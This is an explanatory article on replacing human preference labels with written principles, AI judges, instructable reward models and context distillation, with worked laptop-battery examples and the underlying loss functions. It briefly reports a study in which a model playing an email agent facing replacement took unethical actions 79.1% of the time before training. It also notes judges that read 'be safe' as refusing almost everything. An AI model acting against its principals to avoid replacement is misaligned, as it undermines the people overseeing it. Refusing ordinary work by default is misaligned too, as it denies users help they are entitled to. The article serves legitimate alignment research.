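# Replacing human labels for many behavioural conditions with written principles, synthetic feedback and context distillation

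## What human labels supply and how principles could replace them

Pretraining teaches a large language model to continue text but does not settle how it should answer a question, so developers train it further, and they have relied on people for much of this later stage. Contractors read two responses to the same prompt and record which is better; each record is a preference label. This suits a developer who wants one behaviour everywhere, but many want short answers in one product, detailed ones in another, and stricter handling of medical dosing questions in a third. A behavioural condition is a situation, deployment or instruction under which a developer wants a particular behaviour, and each new condition usually needs new labels. Developers can instead write a principle, a sentence or short text that states what makes a response better or worse, and have a language model apply it.

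A company may run one model behind two products, a customer-service bot that should be brief and a research assistant that should be thorough. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this contrast to argue that the two deployments call for different rewards even when the prompt and the responses are identical. If a user of either product asks whether it harms a laptop to stay plugged in, one response might say in two sentences that it does slightly, because a battery ages faster at full charge, and that an 80% charge limit helps. Another might spend six paragraphs on the chemistry, the effect of heat and the open questions before giving the same advice. Both are correct, but the short response is better for the customer-service bot and the long one for the research assistant.

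### From preference labels to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference labels to shape a model's behaviour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the procedure in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 preference labels.

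Those labels train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Nobody tells the network what the number should be. The labels only fix which of two numbers should be higher, and the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons, links the two: the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends on the difference between their scores. Training minimises

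$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the response that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. $D$ is the dataset of labelled pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and $\theta$ are the weights that training adjusts. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability: a difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73% and 3 gives 95%. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the other and large when the order is wrong. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score leaves it unchanged.

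In the third step the reward model trains the policy, the language model whose behaviour the developer wants to change. The policy answers prompts that carry no human labels (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{RL}},\; y\sim \pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y\mid x)} \right].$$

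$D_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the set of training prompts. $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\phi$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ is the same probability before reinforcement learning. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The coefficient $\beta \geq 0$ sets how strongly this movement is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards odd text that happens to score well.

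The KL penalty can be very small. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) set the coefficient at 0.001 and reported a divergence that was typically below 100, so the penalty typically reduced the reward by less than 0.1. A gap of 0.1 moves a Bradley–Terry preference from 50% to about 52.5%. With a penalty this small, the quality of the policy depends almost entirely on the reward model, which is trained only on the labels.

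Those labels are noisy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI's reward models, when trained on four groups of labellers, predicted the choices of a fifth group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Labels also go out of date. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its openly released models, describes collecting human comparisons in weekly batches, because each round of training changed the policy's responses and a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on responses unlike those it learned from. Labellers therefore have to keep judging whatever the model currently writes. A written principle helps with this almost at once, since a model can label new responses in the week they are produced. Whether it also helps supply the judgement itself depends on the model applying the principle as people would.

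### What 200 conditions would cost

A developer who wanted 5,000 comparisons for each of 200 behavioural conditions would need 1,000,000 preference labels. For scale, Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for the Llama 2 chat models, whose users saw a single default behaviour. Labellers treated that behaviour as two conditions, with separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and the total covers both.

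The assumption of 5,000 comparisons per condition is low. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch just to test its reward models, so the test data for five batches would use up all 5,000. Combining settings also increases the number of conditions. Two settings, such as brief or thorough answers and ordinary or strict medical rules, make four combinations, and ten independent two-way settings make 1,024.

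*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a human label cost $0.67 and a language model's label $0.06. At those prices, the million labels would cost $670,000 from humans or $60,000 from a model. The estimate leaves out training annotators, the higher pay of experts and setting up the automatic labelling. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives prices as of 2026 on the order of $1 or higher for a human label and less than $0.01 for a model's. The million labels would then cost roughly $1 million or more from humans and less than $10,000 from a model. Both sources put the price of model labels far below that of human labels, but they do not count the same things, so the comparison between years is loose.

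### Why pooling the labels fails

A developer might hope to save money by pooling: put the labels for both products into one dataset and train one reward model. The loss function shows what happens. Let a share $p$ of the labels on the laptop question come from the customer-service bot and favour the short answer, while the rest favour the long one. Write $d$ for the short answer's score minus the long answer's. The loss on these labels is

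$$-p\,\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-d),$$

and it is lowest where $\sigma(d) = p$. If the shares are equal, $d$ is 0 and neither product gets a usable signal. If 80% of the labels come from the bot, $d$ is about 1.39, the short answer wins everywhere, and reinforcement learning pushes the research assistant towards the answer its users like less. Collecting more labels in the same proportions does not help. It only fixes $d$ more precisely at a value that is wrong for one of the products.

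Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. When labels depend on hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. In their model, this ranking depends on how often a response wins, not by how much. If 60% of labellers mildly prefer a short answer and the other 40% find it useless, the short answer still ranks higher. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns to say less about a grant for low-income students because most of its users have high incomes and prefer other content.

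For a related reason, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. On helpfulness pairs where the labeller had marked one response as significantly better, the helpfulness model scored that response higher 80.7% of the time and the safety model 64.6%. On safety pairs with the same rating, the figures were 94.3% for the safety model and 89.9% for the helpfulness model, whose training data included some safety comparisons. The conflict is therefore real but asymmetric, and not every pair of conditions needs separate reward models. Brevity and thoroughness are a harder case because they conflict on nearly every prompt.

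Training a separate reward model for each of 200 conditions would again require the million labels. The alternative is to give a single reward model the condition that applies. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao et al., 2024) tests this with a dataset of more than 20,000 examples, in which every criterion that favours one response is paired with another that favours the other response. Because of this pairing, every model scored close to 50% without the criterion. With a one-sentence criterion in the input, accuracy rose to 67.9% for the base version of Llama 3 8B, 90.1% for GPT-4 Turbo and 98.5% for the paper's own 7-billion-parameter reward model, which was fine-tuned on the same kind of data. These figures overstate how well the method works, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the dataset and its designers acknowledged that it would be rather easy once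 the criterion was known. On Multifaceted Bench, another group's dataset built around system prompts, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 78.7%.

Pitis and colleagues also split the remaining error into two parts. Let $c$ be the true condition and $\hat{c}$ the condition that the reward model assumes. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in value between two responses, $\Delta_c$ that difference under condition $c$, and let a hat mark the reward model's estimate. Then

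$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \;\leq\; |\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_c| + |\hat{\Delta}_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}|.$$

The first term is the error from misjudging responses under the right condition, and the second is the error from judging them under the wrong one. A company knows which product a conversation belongs to, so it can set $\hat{c} = c$, which makes the second term zero. The remaining error depends on how well the model applies a stated condition. The policy needs the same information as the reward model, so the company must either state the condition in the prompt of a single policy that serves both products or train a separate policy for each.

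### Three places where a principle can enter

A judge is a language model that compares or scores responses, and it can label pairs in place of people. If it is given the laptop question, both answers and the principle "Prefer the response that settles the customer's question in the fewest words", it should pick the short answer. If the principle is instead "Prefer the response that covers the evidence and its limits", it should pick the long one. Its choices replace the human labels in the Bradley–Terry loss. A statistical review, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes this change as replacing the probability that a human prefers a response with an AI proxy, and raises the questions of how well the proxy matches that probability and how its bias affects later training.

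Bias matters more with an AI judge than with human labellers. The *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* textbook describes human data as high in noise and low in bias. Random errors shrink the score difference $d$ towards zero without changing its sign, and they average out over many labels. A judge that treats "brief" as "curt" makes the same mistake on every pair, so collecting more labels from it will not correct the mistake.

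**When a reward model scores an answer**, it can take the principle $P$ as part of its input, so the score $r_\theta(x, y, P)$ depends on the principle. Such an instructable reward model can rank the two laptop answers one way for the bot and the opposite way for the research assistant, because the condition is no longer hidden. If the company rewords the bot's principle, it keeps the reward model and retrains only the policy. If it had used the principle only for labelling, it would first have to relabel the pairs and retrain the reward model.

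In context distillation, the developer puts the principle into the prompt of one model, the teacher, collects its answers, and trains a student model to give the same answers without the prompt. This requires neither preference labels nor a reward model, but the student also learns any flaws in the teacher's answers. If the principle asks for thoroughness and the teacher's answers are merely long, the student's will be too.

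### What each method took over from people, 2021 to 2026

Context distillation came first, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Askell, Bai and colleagues made a model behave like a helpful assistant by giving it a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of 14 invented conversations that two of them had written without much polishing. The prompt replaced a demonstration dataset, and distillation trained the model to behave similarly without the prompt. Contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53% of the time, so little was lost. People still wrote every example and judged the models in about 6,000 comparisons. The prompt contained no principles, only examples for the model to generalise from.

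Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) switched to written principles in *Constitutional AI*, partly so that they could change the objective without waiting for new human labels. In the first stage of their method, a model trained only for helpfulness answers a prompt designed to draw out harmful content, criticises its answer under a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. The developers then fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewrites. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt, and a judge chooses between them using one of 16 principles. These choices train a reward model, which is not given the principles, and reinforcement learning proceeds as in RLHF.

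The judge replaced human labellers only for harm, making 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. The reward model still learned from 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and the starting model had already learned to be helpful from human labels. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and the researchers wrote the judge's worked examples.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities. However, the workers who produced the older labels were asked only to choose the more harmless response, which probably rewarded evasion, while those in the new tests were told to prefer refusals that included an explanation. The human-trained models were therefore tested on a condition that their labels did not cover. This weakens the case that the judge labelled better than people, and it shows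 how labels can become outdated when the instructions behind them change.

*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) also dispensed with the helpfulness labels. Its method, SELF-ALIGN, prompts a base model that has had no RLHF with 16 principles and five worked examples, in which the assistant notes which principles apply before it answers. The model answers synthetic questions under this prompt and then trains on its own answers with the prompt removed. People wrote fewer than 300 lines, including 195 seed prompts for generating the questions. The researchers also had to notice that the first model's answers were too short, so they wrote another prompt asking for fuller answers and distilled that as well.

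*SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023), from much the same team, added an instructable reward model, which learns from a judge's comparisons under stated principles. The resulting assistant, Dromedary-2, used six worked examples, 31 principles and no human preference labels. It scored 7.4 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, against 6.9 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which used 1,418,091 labels. A language model grades MT-Bench, so the result does not show that people would agree. Instead of labelling preferences, people read the policy's outputs, looked for bad habits such as self-praise, and wrote a principle against each.

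By October 2026 models were also writing the training tasks. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) gave an existing chat model a specification of eight sections and a short list of domains and threats. The model wrote 14,274 training prompts and a rubric (a list of separately scored criteria) for each, then graded its own answers. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate at which the model resorted to unethical actions in a test where it played an email agent facing replacement fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. General principles alone were not a sufficient reward. When reinforcement learning rewarded only adherence to the specification, the model's score for carrying out harmful tool-use requests rose from 22.6 before training to 26.7. With both the specification and rubric rewards, it fell to 14.9.

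## Writing the principles and choosing which apply to a prompt

Constitutional AI's judge used 16 principles, Dromedary-2 used 31, and Yu and colleagues wrote 200 for RewardAnything. The developer has to decide how many principles to write, how exact to make each one, which takes precedence in a conflict, and which ones to give the judge for a given prompt. The developer makes these decisions before any synthetic labels are generated, and a mistake in a principle's wording can affect every label made under it.

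### From a vague principle to a testable one

Suppose the company's first draft of a principle for its customer-service bot is "Prefer the response that is helpful and concise." The judge has to work out what both adjectives mean. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one human annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. For the laptop question, an informative answer explains how batteries age, and an actionable one recommends the 80% charge limit. The draft also gives no way to choose between the two-sentence answer and a bare "Yes, slightly", which is more concise but less helpful.

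*C3AI* (2025), a framework for choosing principles, distinguishes principles worded as traits, such as "Choose the response that is most reliable", from principles worded as behaviours, such as "Choose the response that avoids giving advice", which a reader can look for in the text. The company could reword its draft as a behaviour by writing "Prefer the response that is at most two sentences long." Anyone can apply that principle, but it gives the wrong result when a customer asks how to reset a router and the procedure has seven steps.

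A better version makes usefulness a condition and lets length decide only between responses that meet it:

> A response passes if it answers the question asked and includes every step or safety warning the customer needs in order to act. Prefer a response that passes to one that does not. If both pass, prefer the one with fewer words. If neither passes, prefer the one that leaves out less.

On the laptop question, the two-sentence answer and the six-paragraph answer both pass, and the shorter one wins. "Yes, slightly" fails because it does not tell the customer what to do. On the router question, the answer with all seven steps beats a two-sentence summary. Deciding what a customer "needs" still takes judgement, so the company should add a few worked examples. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly advise human annotation projects to use concrete rubrics with examples, and to split a broad criterion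 such as "high quality" into narrower ones such as "accurate" and "complete".

### How a judge fills the gaps in a vague rule

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, encountered a problem with vague rules while training Llama 3.1 8B to behave as it claimed to. The model wrote a rule describing how it handled a category of requests, such as those involving personal data, and separately answered a request from that category. A judge checked whether the answer complied with the rule, and reinforcement learning raised the rate of agreement by changing the rules, the answers or both.

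Models trained this way often drifted towards one rule, "be safe", for every category. The rule was hard to contradict because a judge that takes safety to mean refusing almost everything will accept a refusal, while a judge with a looser idea of safety will accept an answer to the same request. With only one judge, its prior assumptions determine how the rule is read. A company that wrote "be safe" as its principle for medical dosing questions would therefore be training on the judge's policy rather than its own.

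Pres and colleagues responded by changing both the rules and the judging. They asked the model for "concrete, testable criteria" covering what it would not write, what it would write and under which conditions. They also replaced the single judge with eight jurors. Four had instructions to favour utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics or care ethics, and the other four had instructions to reject one of these. Each juror $j$ produced a score from its probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" to the question of whether the response complied, and the reward was the average:

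$$\phi = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} \frac{P_j(\text{yes})}{P_j(\text{yes}) + P_j(\text{no})}.$$

A rule that splits the jurors evenly scores about 0.5, while one that they all read the same way can reach 1, so training favours rules that leave less to interpretation. A developer could test hand-written principles the same way before training, by showing a draft to several differently prompted judges and rewriting it wherever they disagree. However, agreement would be weaker evidence of a clear rule than it seems. All eight jurors were the same small model under different prompts, and Pres and colleagues found it hard to ensure that they applied the rule rather than their own idea of a good response.

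The trained rules were much better guides to behaviour. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read each rule and wrote new requests near its boundary, some that the model should refuse and some that it should answer. Before training, the model refused 36% of the requests it should have refused. After training on the rules alone, it refused 92% of them and still answered 99% of those it should have answered. This gain does not reflect precision alone, because training also fitted the rules to what the model already did.

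Some of the new rules were specific but useless because they did not address the request. In one request, from a category on AI identity and human control, the assistant was asked to rule on a family's holiday plans and declare the matter closed. The trained rule for that category listed hacking credit card systems, instructions for suicide and sexual descriptions of minors. None of these concerns an assistant giving orders to a family, so the model could issue the ruling and still comply with the rule. Pres and colleagues also found that when a second model, Qwen3-8B, rarely refused anything in the training data, vague and specific rules could earn similar scores, because nothing tested how the rules handled refusals.

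Test cases for a principle like this one therefore need to include some where it favours the short answer and some where it favours a longer one. The laptop question alone cannot distinguish the company's careful version from "prefer fewer words", since both favour the short answer. A useful second case is a customer whose laptop battery has swollen. A reply that also says to switch the laptop off and take it to a repair shop should be preferred to the shorter "No, don't charge it".

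The company also can't get the research assistant's principle by negating the bot's. Sun and colleagues wrote a negative counterpart for each of SALMON's principles to make the reward model's training more varied. Their Concise principle calls for an efficient, succinct answer that conveys the necessary information, while its negative calls for a response that avoids addressing the task at all. A reward model trained on this pair has been given evasiveness as the opposite of concision. The research assistant needs thoroughness, so the company should write that principle out in full.

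### General principles and specific ones

Because exact wording takes so much work, a developer may prefer to write one broad principle and rely on the model to generalise from it. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) tested this with a short set of statements telling the judge to prefer responses that were beneficial to humanity. The largest models learned to avoid harmful behaviour that the statements did not name, although more detailed principles gave finer control over particular harms. The researchers chose the statements "somewhat arbitrarily" and did not try to improve them, so the experiment does not show how the best general principle would compare with the best specific ones.

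The result also depends on the subject. A model's training data includes a great deal of text about what harms people, and much of it is consistent, so a broad appeal to humanity's benefit helps the judge on that subject. It does not help with the laptop question, where neither answer serves humanity better. Broad principles can provide a shared background for all 200 conditions, but they cannot distinguish one condition from another.

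Later work has tended to combine general principles with guidance specific to each prompt. SIGMA needed both a general specification and a rubric for each prompt to reduce harmful tool use, which fits the idea that a general specification lacks too much of the detail needed to score a particular answer.

Bell, Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, combine general and contextual principles when drafting the constitution itself. They draw the general principles from what users say they value in AI, and the contextual ones from the reasons annotators give for preferring one response to another. Asking for reasons helps because it is impossible to tell from a preference label alone whether the annotator liked the short laptop answer for its brevity or for the 80% tip. Participants preferred the resulting constitution to one produced by an earlier method, Inverse Constitutional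 AI, both for themselves and for governing AI widely. However, they were judging only the documents, so the result doesn't show how well a judge would apply the constitution they preferred.

Ghafouri and colleagues give a reason to doubt even that survey answers show which principles people like. Most people agree when asked whether an AI should be helpful or respect autonomy, but some of them may never have thought about it. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, in which people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. They also suggest that people may endorse "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" at different rates, though they treat the two as logically equivalent. If so, two companies surveying the same customers could end up with different constitutions because they phrased their questions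 differently.

They did not test this on principles. Their closest evidence comes from harm ratings, where the same annotators scored prompts that the researchers judged to have the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of 281 such comparisons, the two scores were more than 30 points apart on a 100-point scale. The comparisons came from only three pairs of prompts, and rating a prompt differs from endorsing a principle, so the argument about constitutions remains plausible but unproven. Still, it suggests that the company's survey would be better if it showed customers the two laptop answers and asked which they would rather receive, instead of asking whether they value brevity. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise propose forcing people to make trade-offs, to see whether what they endorse in the abstract predicts what they choose.

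### How many principles, and how often each one matters

A longer list of principles covers more situations, but most of the principles will be irrelevant to any given situation. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) checked the original Constitutional AI principles against comparisons from two public preference datasets. Each principle was irrelevant or gave no reason to prefer either response in more than half of the comparisons.

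Constitutional AI draws one principle at random for each comparison, and on data like these that principle would usually favour neither response. A judge that has to choose anyway will choose for some other reason, perhaps the length or order of the responses, and its label will look the same as one based on the principle. Showing the judge several principles at once reduces this risk. If each principle were irrelevant half the time, independently of the others, three principles would all be irrelevant in one comparison out of eight. The actual share would probably be higher, because principles about related harms tend to be irrelevant to the same prompts.

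The judge could instead consider every principle separately and average the results. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* suggests this as a way to get better labels but leaves it to future work because of the computation involved. At 2023 prices, 16 model judgements would have cost more than a single human label, but at 2026 prices they cost under 16 cents. However, averaging gives an irrelevant principle the same weight as a decisive one unless the judge can abstain.

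### Ranking principles that conflict

In the swollen battery example, brevity conflicts with safety. A common way to settle such conflicts is to score each response on every principle and take a weighted sum. For example, the reply "No" might score 1 for brevity and 0 for including the safety steps, while the fuller reply scores 0.4 and 1. If safety has weight $w$ and brevity $1-w$, the totals are $1-w$ and $0.4+0.6w$, so the fuller reply wins only when $w$ is above 0.375. The company would have to choose the weight without seeing the case, and a weight that works here may fail for an even shorter reply.

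A strict order avoids the problem because no amount of brevity can make up for a missing warning. However, lower principles then matter only when responses tie on the higher ones. If the judge scores safety from 1 to 100, ties will be rare and brevity will hardly ever count, so the company's rewritten principle makes its first requirement pass or fail.

Yu and colleagues tested how such wording affects a reward model. They varied the priorities in the principle and the clarity of its rules, then measured accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hardest pairs set a correct, concise response against an incorrect one with more detail and formatting. Principles with clear priorities and structured rules generally did better, provided the priorities were the right ones. This finding is limited because RM-Bench rewards correctness, so a principle that puts correctness above style already states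 the benchmark's standard. The experiment supports stating priorities explicitly, but a company still has to work out what its priorities are, and a well-structured principle that puts them in the wrong order will produce the wrong labels more consistently.

If the principles have no stated order of priority, some other part of the system will determine one. When Sun and colleagues built SALMON's training labels, they combined several principles per comparison and let the one with the largest difference in the judge's preference decide. Suppose the judge favours the short reply by 7.4 to 1 under Concise and the fuller reply by 1.6 to 1 under Ethical. The short reply is labelled as better because the preference under Concise is stronger. This rule needs no hand-set weights, but it ranks principles by how easy they are to judge, so concision will often override ethics.

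### Selecting principles for each prompt

Of SALMON's 31 principles, 17 guided the answers the student learned from, and the judge used the other 14 to make comparisons for the reward model. For reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues wrote a different list with a few additions and drew three principles at random for each prompt. They raised the chance of drawing Consistent Reasoning for reasoning prompts and Ethical for red-teaming prompts, which try to provoke harmful answers.

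The reward model reads the three drawn principles, but the policy does not. Over many draws the policy is therefore trained towards the average score,

$$\bar{r}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{S}\big[r_\theta(x,y,S)\big],$$

where $S$ is the set of principles drawn for prompt $x$. Drawing a principle more often gives it more weight in this average, so the adjustments for reasoning and red-teaming prompts amount to setting weights by type of prompt. Random draws also keep the policy from fitting itself to one fixed set of criteria.

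Random selection works least well for principles that matter only occasionally. If three of 15 principles were drawn with equal chances, any given one would be included 20% of the time. If 1% of 31,000 training prompts concerned medical doses, the reward model would be given the dosing principle for about 62 of those 310 prompts. On the other 248, it would score answers on criteria that might have nothing to do with dosing. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the most useful principles depend on the task, which random selection ignores.

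Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, take the opposite approach. Their reward model, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, writes new principles for each prompt after reading the responses it has to score. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1,\dots,y_n$, it works in two steps:

$$\{p_i\}_{i=1}^{m} \sim p_\theta\big(x, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^{n}\big), \qquad C \sim r_\theta\big(x, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^{n}, \{p_i\}_{i=1}^{m}\big).$$

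A single network first generates $m$ principles $p_i$, then writes a critique $C$ that applies them and includes a score from 1 to 10 for each response. For a question about a tax form, it can write criteria about tax forms, which a fixed list of 14 principles is unlikely to contain.

Before training this model, Liu and colleagues checked whether principles improved scoring. They had GPT-4o write principles and score the responses four times for each example, and kept the principles whose scores agreed with the known correct answer. They then compared scoring with no principles, with principles that each model wrote for itself, and with the filtered set. The accuracies below come from Chat Hard, a set of difficult conversational comparisons, and IFEval, which tests instruction following.

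| Model and principles | Chat Hard (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o, self-generated | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o, filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B, none | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B, self-generated | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B, filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

Self-generated principles slightly lowered accuracy in three of the four comparisons. The exception was Gemma on Chat Hard, which gained 4.9 points. Filtered principles raised accuracy in every comparison, by between 1.2 and 8.9 points. However, the filter had access to the correct answers, and a principle written after reading both responses can favour one of them without being a good general criterion. The gains therefore show what well-chosen principles might achieve, but they do not indicate what a developer can expect without labels for choosing them. Gemma's larger gain may be partly due to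 receiving principles from GPT-4o, a stronger model on Chat Hard.

Liu and colleagues train a reward model to write principles and critiques, using examples whose best response is known. In the first stage, the model attempts each example several times. The researchers discard attempts that score the wrong response highest, along with examples the model always gets right, then fine-tune the model on the remaining attempts. For hard examples they sometimes put the correct answer in the prompt, but they found that the critiques then tended to take shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. In the second stage, reinforcement learning gives the model a reward of 1 when the best response receives the highest score and −1 otherwise, which makes the model more likely to write principles that lead to correct rankings.

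At inference time, the developers can sample several sets of principles for the same responses and add up the scores. With eight samples, a scale of 1 to 10 becomes one of 8 to 80, and a bad set of principles supplies only one of the eight scores. Another model, trained to recognise sound principles and critiques, can select which samples to count.

All this depends on preference labels with one correct answer per example. Yu and colleagues object that the method does not account for the diversity of preferences. On the laptop question, DeepSeek's reward model could write a sensible principle about either brevity or completeness, but unless its input specifies which product it is scoring for, it can only follow the preferences reflected in its training labels.

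The two approaches therefore suit different parts of the job. The company can attach a product's principles to every prompt for that product, rather than drawing them at random. A model can then write narrower criteria for each prompt, with those principles in its input to keep the criteria within them. For a dosing question sent to the customer-service bot, the company would always attach the dosing rules, and the model would work out which warnings applied to the drug.

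A much smaller number of human labels can still help in choosing principles. *C3AI* proposes scoring candidate principles against a sample of human preferences before any training, and keeping those that agree best. At 100 labels for each of 200 conditions, this would take 20,000 labels instead of a million. A sample of 100 would be enough to reject a bad principle but not to refine a good one, because when a principle agrees with people about 70% of the time, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, larger than most of the gains in DeepSeek's experiment.

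## Training prompted behaviour into a model by context distillation

Once the company has a principle it trusts, it can put that principle in the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation. This changes the bot's behaviour at once, without training. However, the model has to process the prompt again for every query, which takes time and memory. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) adds that answers typically get worse as the context gets longer. Context distillation is meant to keep the prompt's effect without the prompt itself.

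### From a system prompt to training examples

To distil the customer-service bot's prompt, the company would go through six steps:

1. Write a system prompt with the principle, a few worked examples and any product facts the bot needs.
2. Collect prompts, such as past customer questions. They need no answers.
3. Give the teacher the system prompt with each question and record its answers.
4. Have a judge read the answers and discard those that break the principle.
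5. Delete the system prompt from every remaining example, leaving a question and an answer.
6. Fine-tune the student on these pairs. It usually starts from the same weights as the teacher.

Sun and colleagues used a version of this procedure, SELF-ALIGN, for the first stage of training Dromedary-2. The teacher was the base version of Llama 2 70B, and its prompt contained the 17 principles and six worked examples. In the examples, the assistant uses internal thoughts to identify the rules that apply, which lets the model choose among them before it answers. The roughly 150,000 questions came from four public collections, and Sun and colleagues kept only the first query of each conversation.

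The resulting model scored 6.91 on MT-Bench before any reinforcement learning, against 6.88 for the Llama 2 chat model. It led by 7.48 to 7.04 on the opening questions of the test conversations but trailed by 6.34 to 6.73 on the follow-ups, probably because it had trained only on opening queries. A company that distils its prompt on single questions would probably have the same problem when customers reply.

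### What the student learns to match

Let $c$ be the system prompt and $x$ the user's prompt. The teacher's distribution over answers is $\pi_T(y\mid c,x)$, and the student's, without the system prompt, is $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Context distillation minimises the KL divergence between the two, averaged over prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid c,x)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T(\cdot\mid c,x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid c,x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right].$$

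The numerator does not depend on the student's weights $\theta$, so minimising the loss raises the probability that the student gives to the teacher's answers, as ordinary fine-tuning on those answers does. A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can also train the student to match them word by word, which gives a less noisy signal than one sampled answer. Researchers call this direction of the divergence the forward KL because it averages over the teacher's answers.

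The average over $x$ matters as much as the divergence. Charakorn and colleagues point out that distilling on a single query risks overfitting, because the student can learn the answer to the laptop question without learning to be brief. They count a context as internalised only when the student behaves as though the context were still there across many queries.

With one system prompt and a capable enough student, the loss can reach zero, and the student then answers exactly as the prompted teacher would. This is not true when the company distils several system prompts into one student.

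### Two prompts in one student

Suppose the company distils the customer-service bot's prompt and the research assistant's prompt into one student model and removes both from its input. Some training examples then pair the laptop question with a short answer and others with a long one, and nothing in the input explains the difference.

For a given $x$, let $w_c$ be the probability that the example came from condition $c$, so that the weights sum to 1. Write $p_c$ for the teacher's distribution under condition $c$ and $q$ for the student's. The student has to choose a single $q$ to minimise the weighted loss $\sum_c w_c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_c\|q)$. Define the mixture of the teachers as $m = \sum_c w_c\,p_c$. Adding and subtracting $\log m$ inside the divergence gives

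$$\sum_c w_c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_c\,\|\,q) = \sum_c w_c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_c\,\|\,m) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(m\,\|\,q).$$

The first sum on the right does not contain $q$, so the student cannot change it. The last term is never negative and equals zero only when $q = m$. The best possible student is therefore the mixture $m$, which weights each teacher by how likely its condition is for that prompt.

To see what this does to the laptop question, take three possible answers and some invented probabilities, with the two system prompts used equally often:

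| Answer | Teacher, brief prompt | Teacher, thorough prompt | Best student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.405 |
| One paragraph | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.190 |
| Six paragraphs | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.405 |

The student sends six paragraphs to about 40% of the customers who ask and two sentences to about 40% of the researchers, rather than sending everyone a medium-length answer. The loss cannot fall below 0.51 here (in natural-log units), even with more examples or a larger student.

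If 80% of the examples come from the customer-service bot, the distilled student gives the short answer 64% of the time and the long one 17% of the time, whichever product the user has open. Under a pooled reward model, the long answer would disappear.

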